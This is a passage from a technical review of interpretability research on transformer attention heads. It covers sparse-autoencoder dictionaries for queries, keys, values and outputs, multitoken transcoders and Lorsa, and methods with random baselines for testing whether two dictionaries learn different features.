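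Attribution was more useful for a head that attends to the odd one out. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the five was foreign, the country attended most to that city 98% of the time. The country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and near zero with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

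On ordinary text, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The largest pair, a query feature for Ivory Coast and a key feature for Zambia, accounted for this attention. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, so part of the original attention must have been specific to Ivory Coast or its context.

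### One match, many pairs

These experiments show that residual-stream latents can describe attention, and the interventions show that some of the descriptions are causally relevant. But neither shows that a latent is the smallest or most natural unit for a head. If an SAE splits one query-side property into ten latents and one key-side property into ten more, and all of them are active, a single match between two directions becomes 100 terms. Each term may be interpretable but contribute only 1% of the score.

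The Gemma 2 feature tables mentioned earlier, which ignore rotary position, contain a small example of this. Many of their largest entries pair a latent with itself. In head 7, two latents whose automatic labels concern LaTeX formatting and conjunctions have these entries:

| | Key: LaTeX | Key: conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: LaTeX** | 0.286 | −0.285 |
| **Query: conjunctions** | −0.273 | 0.271 |

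Each latent has a positive score with itself and a negative score with the other. A single pair of directions explains all four entries, because the table is almost exactly a product of one number per row and one number per column. The unit the head works with may therefore be a contrast between the two latents. The table for "Mary Sue" has the opposite structure and needs two matches.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers raises the same problem on a larger scale. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activate it most. Depending on the context, it attends to the correct answer, to the relevant part of a sentiment task, or to content that a speaker in a dialogue is about to mention. The head seems to do the same thing each time, finding content that the model has marked as relevant, but different features are active in each case.

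These key-side features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but $W_K$ maps them close together. A dictionary trained on this head's keys might represent them all with one latent for "relevant content". That latent could be a better unit for understanding this head than the many specific ones, even though the residual-stream dictionary contains all the information.

The closeness of the features is weak evidence by itself. Among 10 million random directions in a 64-dimensional head space, the nearest to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.6 by chance. The theme shared by the nearest features is more persuasive, but Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced that the head has a single function. The cosine also depends on the basis of the head space, so a better test would be whether the head's actual queries give these features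 similar scores.

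## Dictionaries for what a head moves

Once a head's attention pattern is fixed, its output is a linear function of the residual stream. Researchers have therefore had more success with dictionaries for the information that heads move, though they have mostly trained these dictionaries on something other than the values.

### Outputs are mixtures of values

Write $z_i^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j$ for the mixed value of head $h$ at position $i$. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues join the mixed values of a layer's 12 heads into one vector $z_i$ of 768 numbers and train an SAE on it. The encoder direction $w_m$ of each latent then has 12 slices, one per head. Leaving out offsets, the latent's activity before the ReLU is

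$$w_m \cdot z_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, (w_m^h)^T W_V^h\, x_j$$

Each term belongs to one head and one attended token, and the terms add up exactly. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. If they also hold layer normalisation fixed, they can split $x_j$ into the outputs of earlier layers and trace a latent back through several attention layers. The method cannot trace latents through MLPs, because they are non-linear, and it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

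A dictionary of outputs still differs from a dictionary of values, because each output is a weighted sum over positions. In the earlier example with four features, a value dictionary needed three latents, but the mixed value was only (0, 0.05). If every text looked like that one, an output dictionary would need only one latent.

The sum also does not show how many tokens contributed to a latent's activity. An activity of 0.9 could come from one token with an attention weight of 0.9, or from nine tokens with a weight of 0.1 each. The latent's activity is the same in both cases, but direct feature attribution can distinguish them. However, an output dictionary does not use latents to represent tokens that receive almost no attention.

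An output latent is therefore active only when the head attends to a suitable token and that token contains the right information.

### Three families of output latents

Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 randomly chosen live latents in each layer of GPT-2 Small and judged 60% to 97% of them interpretable, depending on the layer, with an average of 80%. They judged 66% interpretable in the one layer of Gemma-2B they tested. The samples were small, and the judgements were subjective.

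Three families of latents recurred across the models:

- Induction latents signal that a particular token should come next because of a repeated sequence. In a two-layer model, one is active on the second "black" in a text that has already contained "blackboard", and it promotes "board".
- Short-range context latents are active for a limited stretch, such as a sentence that is a question.
- Long-range context latents describe the wider text, for example that it is about pets.

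The researchers checked the "board" latent against a simple rule for when induction should predict "board". In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but the latent did not activate. In many of these cases, another token was a stronger candidate for induction. We would expect this if the latent depends on where the head attends as well as on what is available to copy.

### Assigning latents to heads

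Training on $z$ instead of the layer's final output makes it possible to ask which heads write a latent. The decoder direction $d_m$ also has one slice per head, and the weight-based attribution of latent $m$ to head $h$ is that slice's share of the total length:

$$\frac{\lVert d_m^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_m^{h'} \rVert}$$

If two slices have lengths 3 and 1 and the others are zero, the attributions are 75% and 25%.

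These percentages depend on the arbitrary basis of each head's values. If a latent has two equal slices, doubling one head's $W_V$ and halving its $W_O$ would change the attributions to 67% and 33%. Measuring the length of $W_O^h d_m^h$, which is what the slice adds to the residual stream, would avoid this problem.

Kissane and colleagues used the attributions to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they looked at the ten latents with the highest attribution. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform two or more unrelated tasks.

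They confirmed one case without an SAE. The latents for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. On synthetic texts for each task, disabling 10.2 increased the loss more than disabling any other head in layer 10.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten latents are a small sample, so a head with ten related latents may have other tasks. But ten latents that look unrelated may share a theme that the researchers missed, as with the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to select whatever content the model has marked as relevant.

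### Two induction heads with different conditions

The output latents also helped explain why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Many of the top latents for head 5.1 were active only when at least two tokens of an earlier sequence had recurred, as in "ABC … AB", where induction predicts C. This suggested that 5.1 needs a longer match than the other induction head in its layer, 5.5.

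Kissane and colleagues tested this by measuring attention directly. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1's average attention weight on the token that induction predicts was below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. For head 5.5, the average was already about 0.7 after one matching token. They then took natural texts with long matches and replaced one of the repeated tokens so that only one still matched. The average weight fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

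Both heads copy the token that followed the match, so they differ in when they attend to it. A dictionary of outputs revealed this query-key difference because its latents combine what a head copies with when it attends. The paper does not explain how either head's queries and keys produce the difference.

The information one head moves can also affect where another head attends. In indirect object identification (IOI), the S-inhibition heads pass a signal about position to the name movers' queries, and Kissane and colleagues used the latents of their dictionary to interpret this signal. They removed latents one at a time from the output of layer 5 and found three whose removal noticeably reduced the margin between the names. All three were active on a repeated name, and their activation depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and".

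To test this, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. After changing both names, their absolute positions and the distance between the repetitions, 93% of the margin remained, as long as each name stayed on the same side of "and". After changing only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. The percentages are relative to replacing the outputs with zeros.

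### Features spread across heads

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per layer because several heads may write parts of the same feature. Others, including Friedman and colleagues, have separated the heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a transcoder for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoder has a separate encoder for each head but a joint decoder. Separate encoders prevent a latent from mixing the heads' outputs, but a feature that several heads produce together needs several latents.

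How much this matters depends on attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer performs more attention tasks than it has heads by dividing each task among several heads and using each head for several tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives an example with known tasks. A three-head model had to solve two regression problems, and every head contributed to both. One head contributed positively to the second problem and negatively to the first.

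Multitoken transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues developed at Anthropic, allow for such sharing. Their encoder works on the source position, meaning the token that a head attends to. Each feature $m$ has an activity $f_m(x_j)$ there, a decoder direction $d_m$ and a head loading vector $\ell_m$, which states how much the feature uses each head's attention pattern. The predicted output of the attention layer is

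$$\hat y_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_m^h A^h_{ij}\Big) f_m(x_j)$$

apart from offsets. The researchers also add an artificial head that attends only to the current token, which lets the same network imitate an MLP when they train it to predict the residual stream after the whole layer.

Loadings can be negative. Suppose one head gives the current and previous tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A feature with loadings of 1 and −1 on these heads has weights of 0.5 and −0.5, which no single head could produce. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, but they were not sure what these features do.

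They trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many features had readable patterns. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as a 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical loadings. Other groups with similar loadings seemed to track the position in a sentence, predict delimiters or perform induction in code.

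To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Redundancy between heads could explain part of the result. If two heads copy the same token, the unrestricted version can describe both with one feature, while the restricted version needs two. The number of active features would double even if neither head mixed unrelated tasks. Redundancy is a harder way to explain the poorer quality of the restricted features, but that assessment of quality is qualitative.

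Sharing between heads also makes circuits harder to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) says that QK attribution has made progress on attention patterns, but that superposition across heads means the method's dense head loadings do not usually give simple attention circuits.

### Should the encoder know about attention?

A multitoken transcoder jointly learns which features to read from a token and how the heads move them. Jermyn and colleagues wanted to know whether learning the two together helps. If it doesn't, we could send the latents of an ordinary SAE through the heads instead.

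In their first comparison, they moved each SAE latent through whichever head moved it most in a given text. The multitoken transcoder's features looked only somewhat cleaner than these latents. In the second, they trained an SAE together with a decoder that moved each latent through one head, and did not let the attention task change the SAE's encoder. Many of the features were vague or combined several meanings. Compared with a single-head multitoken transcoder, this version had somewhat lower error when very few features were active, and similar or substantially higher error otherwise.

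Jermyn and colleagues conclude that what information moves and where it moves are probably coupled, so researchers should study them together. The second comparison is also direct evidence that an SAE trained without regard to attention finds worse units for describing attention.

But the comparison changes two things at once. An encoder trained on the attention task can favour features that the OV maps amplify and features that suit a particular head's pattern, and only the second effect involves coupling. To separate the two, one could train an encoder to reconstruct the heads' values without information about their patterns, and then move its latents through the heads. If this encoder did as well as the multitoken transcoder, the advantage would come from the OV maps alone.

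### The few dictionaries trained on values

Few researchers have trained SAEs on values alone. Makelov and colleagues did so for the value sites in the IOI circuit. Jermyn and colleagues trained three on the 18-layer model. One used the joined values of all the heads in layer 4, another used those in layer 10, and the third used both. They chose layers 4 and 10 because the clearest induction heads are there.

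At the same reconstruction error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active latents as the two single-layer SAEs combined. Jermyn and colleagues take this as significant evidence that attention features extend across layers.

Features that persist in the residual stream are a simpler explanation for much of the saving. If a feature stays in a token's residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, it can appear in the values of both layers. Two separate SAEs each need a latent for it, while a joint SAE needs only one. If every feature persisted this way, the saving would be exactly one half, even if the heads in the two layers never attended to the same tokens. The experiment shows that the layers' values have much in common, but values alone contain no information about where the heads attend.

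An SAE trained on the joined values of all the heads is also less specific to attention than it may seem. In GPT-2 Small, the 12 value matrices of a layer, like its key matrices, together have enough dimensions to preserve the entire residual stream. If they do preserve it, the SAE differs from a residual-stream SAE only in which errors it penalises most. A dictionary for one head's 64-dimensional values would be a stronger test of whether the head selects its own features.

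Jermyn and colleagues used their value SAEs to measure how features are spread across heads and layers, but did not report what individual latents represent. The main evidence on what value latents represent therefore still comes from the IOI task, where they mostly represented particular names.

### Lorsa

A multitoken transcoder reuses the patterns of the original heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a replacement layer that learns its own patterns as well. Their method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), consists of thousands of small heads, or units. Unit $m$ reads one direction $w_v^m$ at each attended token and writes one direction $w_o^m$:

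$$z_i^m = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g(m)}_{ij}\, (w_v^m \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{m \in \text{top } K} z_i^m\, w_o^m$$

Only the $K$ most active units contribute at each token. The group $g(m)$ consists of units that share query and key weights, and therefore an attention pattern. Training minimises the error in predicting the original layer's output.

| | Original heads | Lorsa units | Groups sharing query and key weights | Units per group | Active units per token |
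|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 | 128 |

Each group is much like an ordinary head, except that only some of its value dimensions are active on a given token.

To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each unit from examples, then use the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. In each layer of Pythia-160M, they compared 100 Lorsa units with 100 latents from an attention-output SAE of the same size. Lorsa did significantly better in six of the 24 comparisons, the SAE did significantly better in three, and the rest showed no significant difference. By this measure, Lorsa is about as interpretable as the SAE, and unlike the SAE it assigns each unit a single attention pattern.

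Some Lorsa units perform known behaviours, such as induction, copying names and attending to the first token. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, some units attend from every later token in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency. These units resemble Kissane and colleagues' long-range latents, which represent the wider text.

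Lorsa leaves more of the layer's output unexplained than an SAE does, as expected, since it has to predict the output from the residual stream while the SAE receives it as input. Most of Lorsa's units were inactive, a problem that attention-output SAEs share. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to attention outputs occupying only a low-dimensional subspace. Initializing the units in that subspace, with query and key weights from the original heads, greatly reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved the reconstruction. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from He's research group, OpenMOSS, now recommends initializing from the original weights.

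### How many dimensions does "where" need?

He et al. would have preferred units with one-dimensional queries and keys as well as one-dimensional values. They tested smaller query-key dimensions in Pythia-160M while keeping the number of parameters fixed, so larger dimensions had no advantage in parameter count. For example, giving each of 6,000 units its own one-dimensional queries and keys takes about as many parameters as giving 64-dimensional ones to 96 groups of units. Performance dropped severely when the dimension fell below the original 64, and it also dropped when there were fewer groups than original heads.

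This suggests that what a layer moves can be split into single directions much more easily than its rules for where to attend. This is consistent with the trouble Jermyn and colleagues had reproducing attention patterns from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. They mention induction as a possible reason, because a head that finds the token after any of many possible words needs many different matches. Position may be another reason, because Pythia has rotary embeddings and a small head space has few planes in which to represent distance.

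A third test checked whether Lorsa needs new attention patterns. Lorsa left 11.3% of the output variance unexplained when training started from random query and key weights, 11.2% when it started from the original weights, and 12.4% when the original weights stayed fixed. He and colleagues conclude that training finds query-key information that the original weights lack.

The difference is small, so if the fixed groups were copies of the 12 original heads, their 12 attention patterns worked nearly as well as 96 trained ones. Most of Lorsa's success would then come from splitting what the heads move, and only a small part from finding new rules for where they attend.

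### One pattern for several features, and several patterns for one

Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B shows how several units can move different facts about the same token. Given "36+62=", three units copy information about the first number to the last position. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other units do the same for 62.

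According to the documentation, consecutive units share query and key weights. If this also applies to the numbering in the paper, the two units for the last digit of 36 have the same attention pattern, which therefore carries two features. The unit for the approximate size of 36 would have a different pattern that leads to the same token.

He et al. found that units sharing a pattern often do related but distinct things, and that some groups have no clear theme. A 64-dimensional query-key space can contain several independent rules for attending. A unit stays inactive when the attended token lacks its value direction, so the rules that other units in its group depend on may not affect it.

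A single moved feature can also depend on several original patterns. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M, heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to a unit that performs induction for the word "you". He and colleagues counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit in that layer. Their main text reports that about 25% of units are spread across several heads, but the detailed analysis in their appendix gives about half, with a quarter spread over two heads and a quarter over three or more. The concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a similar case, if each checks a different aspect of a statement.

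Most of the features that determine where the "you" unit attends differ from the one it moves, but "you" affects both. The unit's queries depend mainly on latents for the current token, such as "with", "thank" or "do". Its keys depend on latents for the previous token being one of those words, and also on a latent for the current token being "you". Its value depends mainly on "you" or "your".

The evidence about the keys needs some caution because a latent can rank highly on the basis of one unusual text. He and colleagues removed each latent from the keys at positions where the unit was active and recorded the largest change in the attention pattern over a million tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now displays the main query and key features, separately and in pairs, for Lorsa units in Qwen3-1.7B, from a release Neuronpedia dates to April 2026. This should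 make it easier to look for the same overlap in many units.

### When to split a head

Jermyn and colleagues tried a replacement layer of many low-rank heads before they developed multitoken transcoders. Their work led to a criterion for when to split a head into smaller ones. They charge each head

$$\big(\lVert W_Q^T W_K \rVert_* \; \lVert W_O W_V \rVert_*\big)^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

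where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

A head might have four independent rules, such as "keep … in" leading to "mind", each with one singular value of 1 in both matrices. With $\beta = 0.75$, the penalty for this head is $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Splitting the rules into four heads, with one rule each, reduces the total penalty to 4.

Suppose an induction head recognises four different words and can copy four independent kinds of information after any of them. As one head, it again has a penalty of 8. Splitting only what it moves gives four heads that each need the full query-key matrix, for a total penalty of $4 \times 4^{0.75} \approx 11.3$. Splitting it into all 16 combinations of word and information gives a penalty of 16. Minimising the penalty therefore keeps the induction head whole. Lorsa would divide it into four units, but they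 can share the query-key weights, whose duplication raises the penalty here.

In practice, the replacement layer learned some heads for individual rules and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy. Jermyn and colleagues think the training was poorly optimised.

They looked for the same distinction in the head loadings of their multitoken transcoders. Features with similar loadings have similar attention patterns, so the size of a cluster of features roughly measures how many different things one pattern moves. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, whereas the researchers had expected many small clusters for simple rules and a few large ones for induction and other copying. The decoder directions of the two-layer value SAE gave a very similar result. These results suggest that heads range continuously from moving one feature to moving many, although the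 number of features a dictionary learns for a pattern can also depend on how often those features occur in its training text.

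## How to tell whether two dictionaries hold different features

Two residual-stream SAEs that start from different random weights will never have identical latents, so some difference between a key dictionary and a residual-stream SAE is inevitable and does not by itself show that attention uses features of its own. To show that, a researcher needs a measure of similarity that works across both kinds of dictionary and needs to know how much two dictionaries of the same kind differ.

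### Putting latents in a common space

The usual measure is the cosine between two latents' directions, which only makes sense if both directions lie in the same space. An SAE trained on keys has its encoder and decoder directions in head space, while those of a residual-stream SAE are in the residual stream.

Encoder directions can be compared in the residual stream. If a key latent has encoder direction $w$, then

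$$w \cdot k_j = w \cdot W_K x_j = (W_K^T w) \cdot x_j$$

so the latent reads the residual stream along $W_K^T w$. Rewriting the weights and the dictionary in another basis of head space leaves this direction unchanged.

Comparing decoder directions requires mapping the residual latent's direction $d$ into key space, as $W_K d$. A key latent's decoder direction has no unique counterpart in the residual stream, because many residual vectors produce the same key. Liu and Deng used the same mapping from $d$ to $W_K d$ to look for latents with a specialised role in attention.

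The direction $W_K^T w$ always lies in the 64-dimensional subspace that $W_K$ reads. A randomly oriented residual direction has only about 29% of its length in that subspace, so its cosine with any key latent is at most about 0.29. A low cosine may therefore only mean that the residual latent also responds to things the head doesn't use. Projecting the residual direction onto the subspace first removes this ceiling, but high cosines are more common in 64 dimensions than in the full residual space.

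In head space, the problem is the arbitrary basis. One solution is to compare the scores that two key directions $u$ and $v$ produce with the head's actual queries:

$$\cos_q(u, v) = \frac{u^T C_q\, v}{\sqrt{u^T C_q\, u}\,\sqrt{v^T C_q\, v}}, \qquad C_q = \mathbb{E}[q q^T]$$

Suppose the queries are (2, 1) and (2, −1) equally often. The key directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the first produces scores of 3 and 1 with these queries and the second produces 1 and 3, so $\cos_q$ is 0.6 in every basis. To compare query directions, one would average over keys instead, after subtracting each text's mean key. The softmax cancels the mean key's contribution in a model without rotary embeddings. Value directions are simpler to compare, because $W_O$ maps them to the residual stream.

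*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches latents from different layers without comparing their directions. It represents each latent by the 500 hidden states that activate it most, then measures the distance between the two latents' sets. The same method could be used to compare a key latent with a value latent, taking the residual vectors at each latent's most active positions as the hidden states.

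### How similar are random directions?

Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a cosine $Z$ whose distribution is known exactly. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, gives it as

$$\Pr(|Z| > t) = I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{m-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. Half of this probability belongs to positive cosines. A dictionary gives every latent many chances to find a close match, so the relevant baseline is the best match among all its directions. For 24,576 random directions, 32 times the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, the formula gives these medians:

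| | Head space (64 dimensions) | Residual stream (768 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for one given direction | 0.48 | 0.145 |
| Closest pair between two such dictionaries | 0.66 | 0.21 |

If the sign doesn't matter, the best matches rise to about 0.50 and 0.15. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of a relation in the residual stream but no evidence of one in head space. The second row matters when researchers illustrate a claim with their best examples, because the closest pair of features from two unrelated dictionaries can look convincing. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies such extreme angles in general.

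Many researchers count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. Even in 64 dimensions, the chance that any of 24,576 random directions would match a given direction this closely is only about one in a million. But real keys do not vary equally in all directions. If a head's keys varied in only 16 dimensions, the median best match would have a cosine of about 0.82, and most latents would pass the threshold by chance. A baseline for trained dictionaries should therefore come from data with the same covariance as the real activations.

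### Activity, reconstruction and effect

Two latents can also be compared by their activity on the same tokens, which doesn't require their decoder vectors to lie in the same space. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that this measure largely agrees with decoder cosine similarity for two small residual-stream SAEs. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variance in how similar their activity was.

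The agreement may be weaker across queries, keys and values, because features that always occur together have the same activity even when the weights use different directions for them. For queries and keys, the choice of positions also matters. In induction, the query latent "I am D" and the key latent "I follow D" are active at different positions, so their activity at any one token is nearly unrelated. Comparing the query latent at the attending token with the key latent at the attended token would give a high correlation, but that would show that the two match in the head, not that they are the same feature.

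Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines direction and activity. If two latents have a decoder cosine $c$, a cosine $\rho$ between their activities across tokens, and a ratio $r$ between the overall sizes of those activities, the relative squared difference between what they add to the activations is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the result is 0.29, slightly above Li's limit of 0.25, so two high cosines can still leave a sizeable difference.

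In the main test, which used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed a latent, then separately removed its closest counterpart from an SAE trained with another random seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second change reproduced the first to within the same limit for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Li also kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders among the latents. No pair passed then either, although all the decoder cosines were 1.

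Matching latents one to one fails if one dictionary splits a feature into several latents. Rebuilding each latent of one dictionary from the latents of the other solves this. Leask and colleagues did this for decoder directions with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance of the 49,152 directions, using about four latents for each. It split a latent for Einstein, for example, into latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

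For a key latent and a residual-stream SAE, the algebra shows what such a reconstruction can reveal. Apart from constants, the key latent's activity before the ReLU is

$$w \cdot k_j = \sum_m f_m(x_j)\; w^T W_K d_m + w^T W_K e_j$$

The sum over all residual latents is missing only the SAE's error $e_j$, so a reconstruction with no limit on the number of latents is not very informative. The useful measurements are the number of latents the reconstruction needs and the size of the error term. The number of latents shows whether the head selects single latents or responds to sums of many.

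The last measure replaces a head's queries or keys with each dictionary's reconstruction and compares the attention patterns at equal L0. This shows which dictionary is more useful to the head, but two dictionaries can be equally useful and have different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) trained residual-stream SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to its final quality, but only 2% of the SAE's latents strictly matched one in the 500-million-token SAE. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Comparing dictionaries for different targets therefore also requires training them on equal amounts of data.

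### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They matched latents between the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

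Only 42% of latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was 0.10. An interpretable key latent with no counterpart in a residual-stream SAE is therefore weak evidence that the two dictionaries represent different features.

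The overlap depends on the type of SAE and its settings. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, it fell with more latents or more active latents and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues used the ordinary penalty and required only the decoder directions to match, which probably helps explain why they found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports less overlap in larger dictionaries. In SAEs with 512 latents, 91.8% of latents matched across seeds, compared with 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768, although the larger SAEs also had twice as many active latents.

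In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently each latent reappeared across 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. With up to 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable latents, even though automatic explanations of their latents could score well.

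Together, the unstable latents occupied a lower-dimensional subspace that was similar from seed to seed, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. We might expect the same problem in head space, where $W_K$ compresses features from 768 dimensions into 64. A comparison of key dictionaries should therefore also include the subspaces that groups of latents span.

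Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about stability. They take the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ between two dictionaries of $n$ latents and average the absolute cosines:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert a'_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

For TopK SAEs on language-model activations, they report an average of about 0.80. This can be consistent with Paulo and Belrose, because the average can be 0.80 even if many pairs fall below 0.7. On a scale where random directions score 0 and identical ones score 1, an average of 0.80 becomes about 0.76 in GPT-2 Small's residual stream but only about 0.6 in head space, where the chance baseline is higher.

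Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem on when a dictionary is unique. If no two different codes with $k$ active latents give the same activation, then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct sufficiently varied data with $k$ active latents must be the same, up to order and scale. The condition requires any $2k$ dictionary directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 64 dimensions when $k$ exceeds 32. Farrell's dictionaries for induction heads had an L0 of about 90 to 110, so the theorem gives no reason to expect another seed to find the same latents. In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the limit on $k$ is 384.

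### Dictionaries of different sizes and sites

Two dictionaries can appear to hold different features just because they differ in size. Leask and colleagues compared eight residual-stream SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. One of these 657 was active on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE had cosine similarities of around 0.3.

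To find out whether such latents contain new information, the researchers added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while those with a close match tended to increase it because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The researchers based their threshold for a close match on the similarity at which adding latents switched from reducing the error to increasing it, which was about 0.7 in GPT-2 Small and 0.4 in Gemma 2 2B. For head space, researchers would have to find the threshold again.

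Wynroe and Sharkey's ordinary SAEs have about 16,000 latents and their transcoders have 2,400, so the SAEs would likewise contain many latents that the transcoders lack, even if both had the same training target.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs, each with 24,576 latents, on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small. They tested the SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, it has different meanings, as when "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap between teeth in the other. In a good SAE, the latent most active on the word should be the same in both sentences if the meanings match and different if they don't.

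The residual-stream and MLP SAEs had higher $F_1$ scores, which are higher when an SAE uses the same latent for the same meaning. The attention-output SAE had higher specificity, which means it was better at using different latents for different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps to distinguish the meanings of a word. But they point out that an SAE with random activity would have nearly perfect specificity, because it would almost never use the same latent twice. So the attention SAE's high specificity and low $F_1$ could be partly because its latents are less consistent.

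The three SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, which doesn't guarantee the same L0 when the activations differ in scale. The test also doesn't match latents between sites, and it uses the heads' output, so it provides no direct evidence about queries or keys. Stability across seeds may also depend on the site. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for MLP SAEs than for residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2, but not in Pythia. How much dictionaries differ between seeds therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of dictionary.

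### The comparison the question needs

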